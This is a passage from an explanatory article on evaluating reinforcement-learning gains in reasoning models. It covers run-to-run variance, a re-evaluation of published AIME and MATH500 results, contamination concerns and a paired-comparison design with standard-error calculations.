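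*SD-Search* (2026) used five runs per method to compare ways of training models to use a search engine. Its own method averaged 42.8% over several tests and a competing reinforcement learning method averaged 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs. The gap is nearly five times its standard error, so five runs were enough to separate the two methods. A third method, which learns from a stronger teacher model, averaged 42.9%, a tie with the paper's own method. The spread between runs was largest, at 2.2 to 2.8 points, on a test with only 125 questions.

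### Which reported gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions, running the small tests ten times and the large ones three times. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Trained version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS1 | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
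| R1-Distill-1.5B | STILL-3 | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 | 84.9 → 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |

For models that started from R1-Distill-1.5B, most gains were small or disappeared. The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for Open-RS on several tests did not reappear. Hochlehnert and colleagues consider DeepScaleR the only clear and robust improvement in this group. Training from base models produced large gains on MATH500 and other big tests, although part of such gains can come from learning the answer format.

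Their verdict on the weaker gains is somewhat too harsh. One of their charts compares the improvements with the spread of single evaluations, but an average over ten evaluations varies only about a third as much. STILL-3 gained 6.0 points on AIME 2024, which is 2.6 times the standard error from sampling responses and some evidence of a real gain on those 30 questions. The gain of 1.7 points on AIME 2025 is well within the noise, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to new problems.

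Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the weaker results on AIME 2025 as overfitting to older tests. Contamination is a concern, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their opening words. But the model solved only 8.7% of the AIME 2025 questions before training, so those questions may have been too hard for the same training to help. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero gained about as much on the newer test as on the older one.

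They also conclude that supervised training on written solutions works better than reinforcement learning. However, the comparison involves unequal resources, because some of the strongest supervised models were trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that copying a strong model is effective, but not which method works better with equal resources.

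Newer papers still highlight small gains on AIME. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, merge two checkpoints from one training run and report 54.17% on AIME 2024, against 50.83% for the best single checkpoint. With four responses to each of 30 questions, this is 65 correct responses instead of 61. If sampling noise is similar to that of R1-Distill-1.5B, the model from which training started, the difference is about one standard error. Better evidence is that the merged model beat the stronger of its two source checkpoints on all nine mathematics tests, by 2.1 points on average. If the two models were equally likely to win each test, one or the other would win all nine only once in 256 cases.

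### A paired comparison

A careful study would give the base model and the trained model the same questions and analyse the difference on each one. Hard questions tend to be hard for both, so much of the error from the choice of questions cancels. Suppose each model writes $K$ responses per question, and the trained model's responses are divided among $m$ training runs. The squared standard error of the average gain is then approximately

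$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}+\frac{2v}{nK},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the true spread between training runs, $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the gain across questions, and $v$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. For illustration, take the question and sampling variances estimated above for R1-Distill-1.5B, a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' success rates, five training runs and 20 responses per question:

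| Design | Spread between runs | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, a different set for each model | 1 point | 9.6 points |
| The same 30 questions for both | 1 point | 4.5 points |
| The same 500 questions for both | 1 point | 1.2 points |
| The same 500 questions for both | 5 points | 2.5 points |

A true gain of 3 points would usually be visible in the third design and lost in the others.

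The comparison is fair only if both models get the same token limit, answer checker and hardware, and each has its prompt and temperature tuned on problems outside the test set. The researchers should also choose the checkpoint without using the test set, because picking the best of many checkpoints by test score inflates that score. Testing on questions published after the training data were collected reduces the risk of contamination.

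To find out whether reinforcement learning was worth the resources it used, the study also needs a control with the same budget. One option is to sample as many responses from the base model as the training run used, then fine-tune the base model on those the verifier accepts, using ordinary supervised learning. If the control gains just as much, the improvement came from the graded samples rather than from repeatedly updating the policy that produced them.
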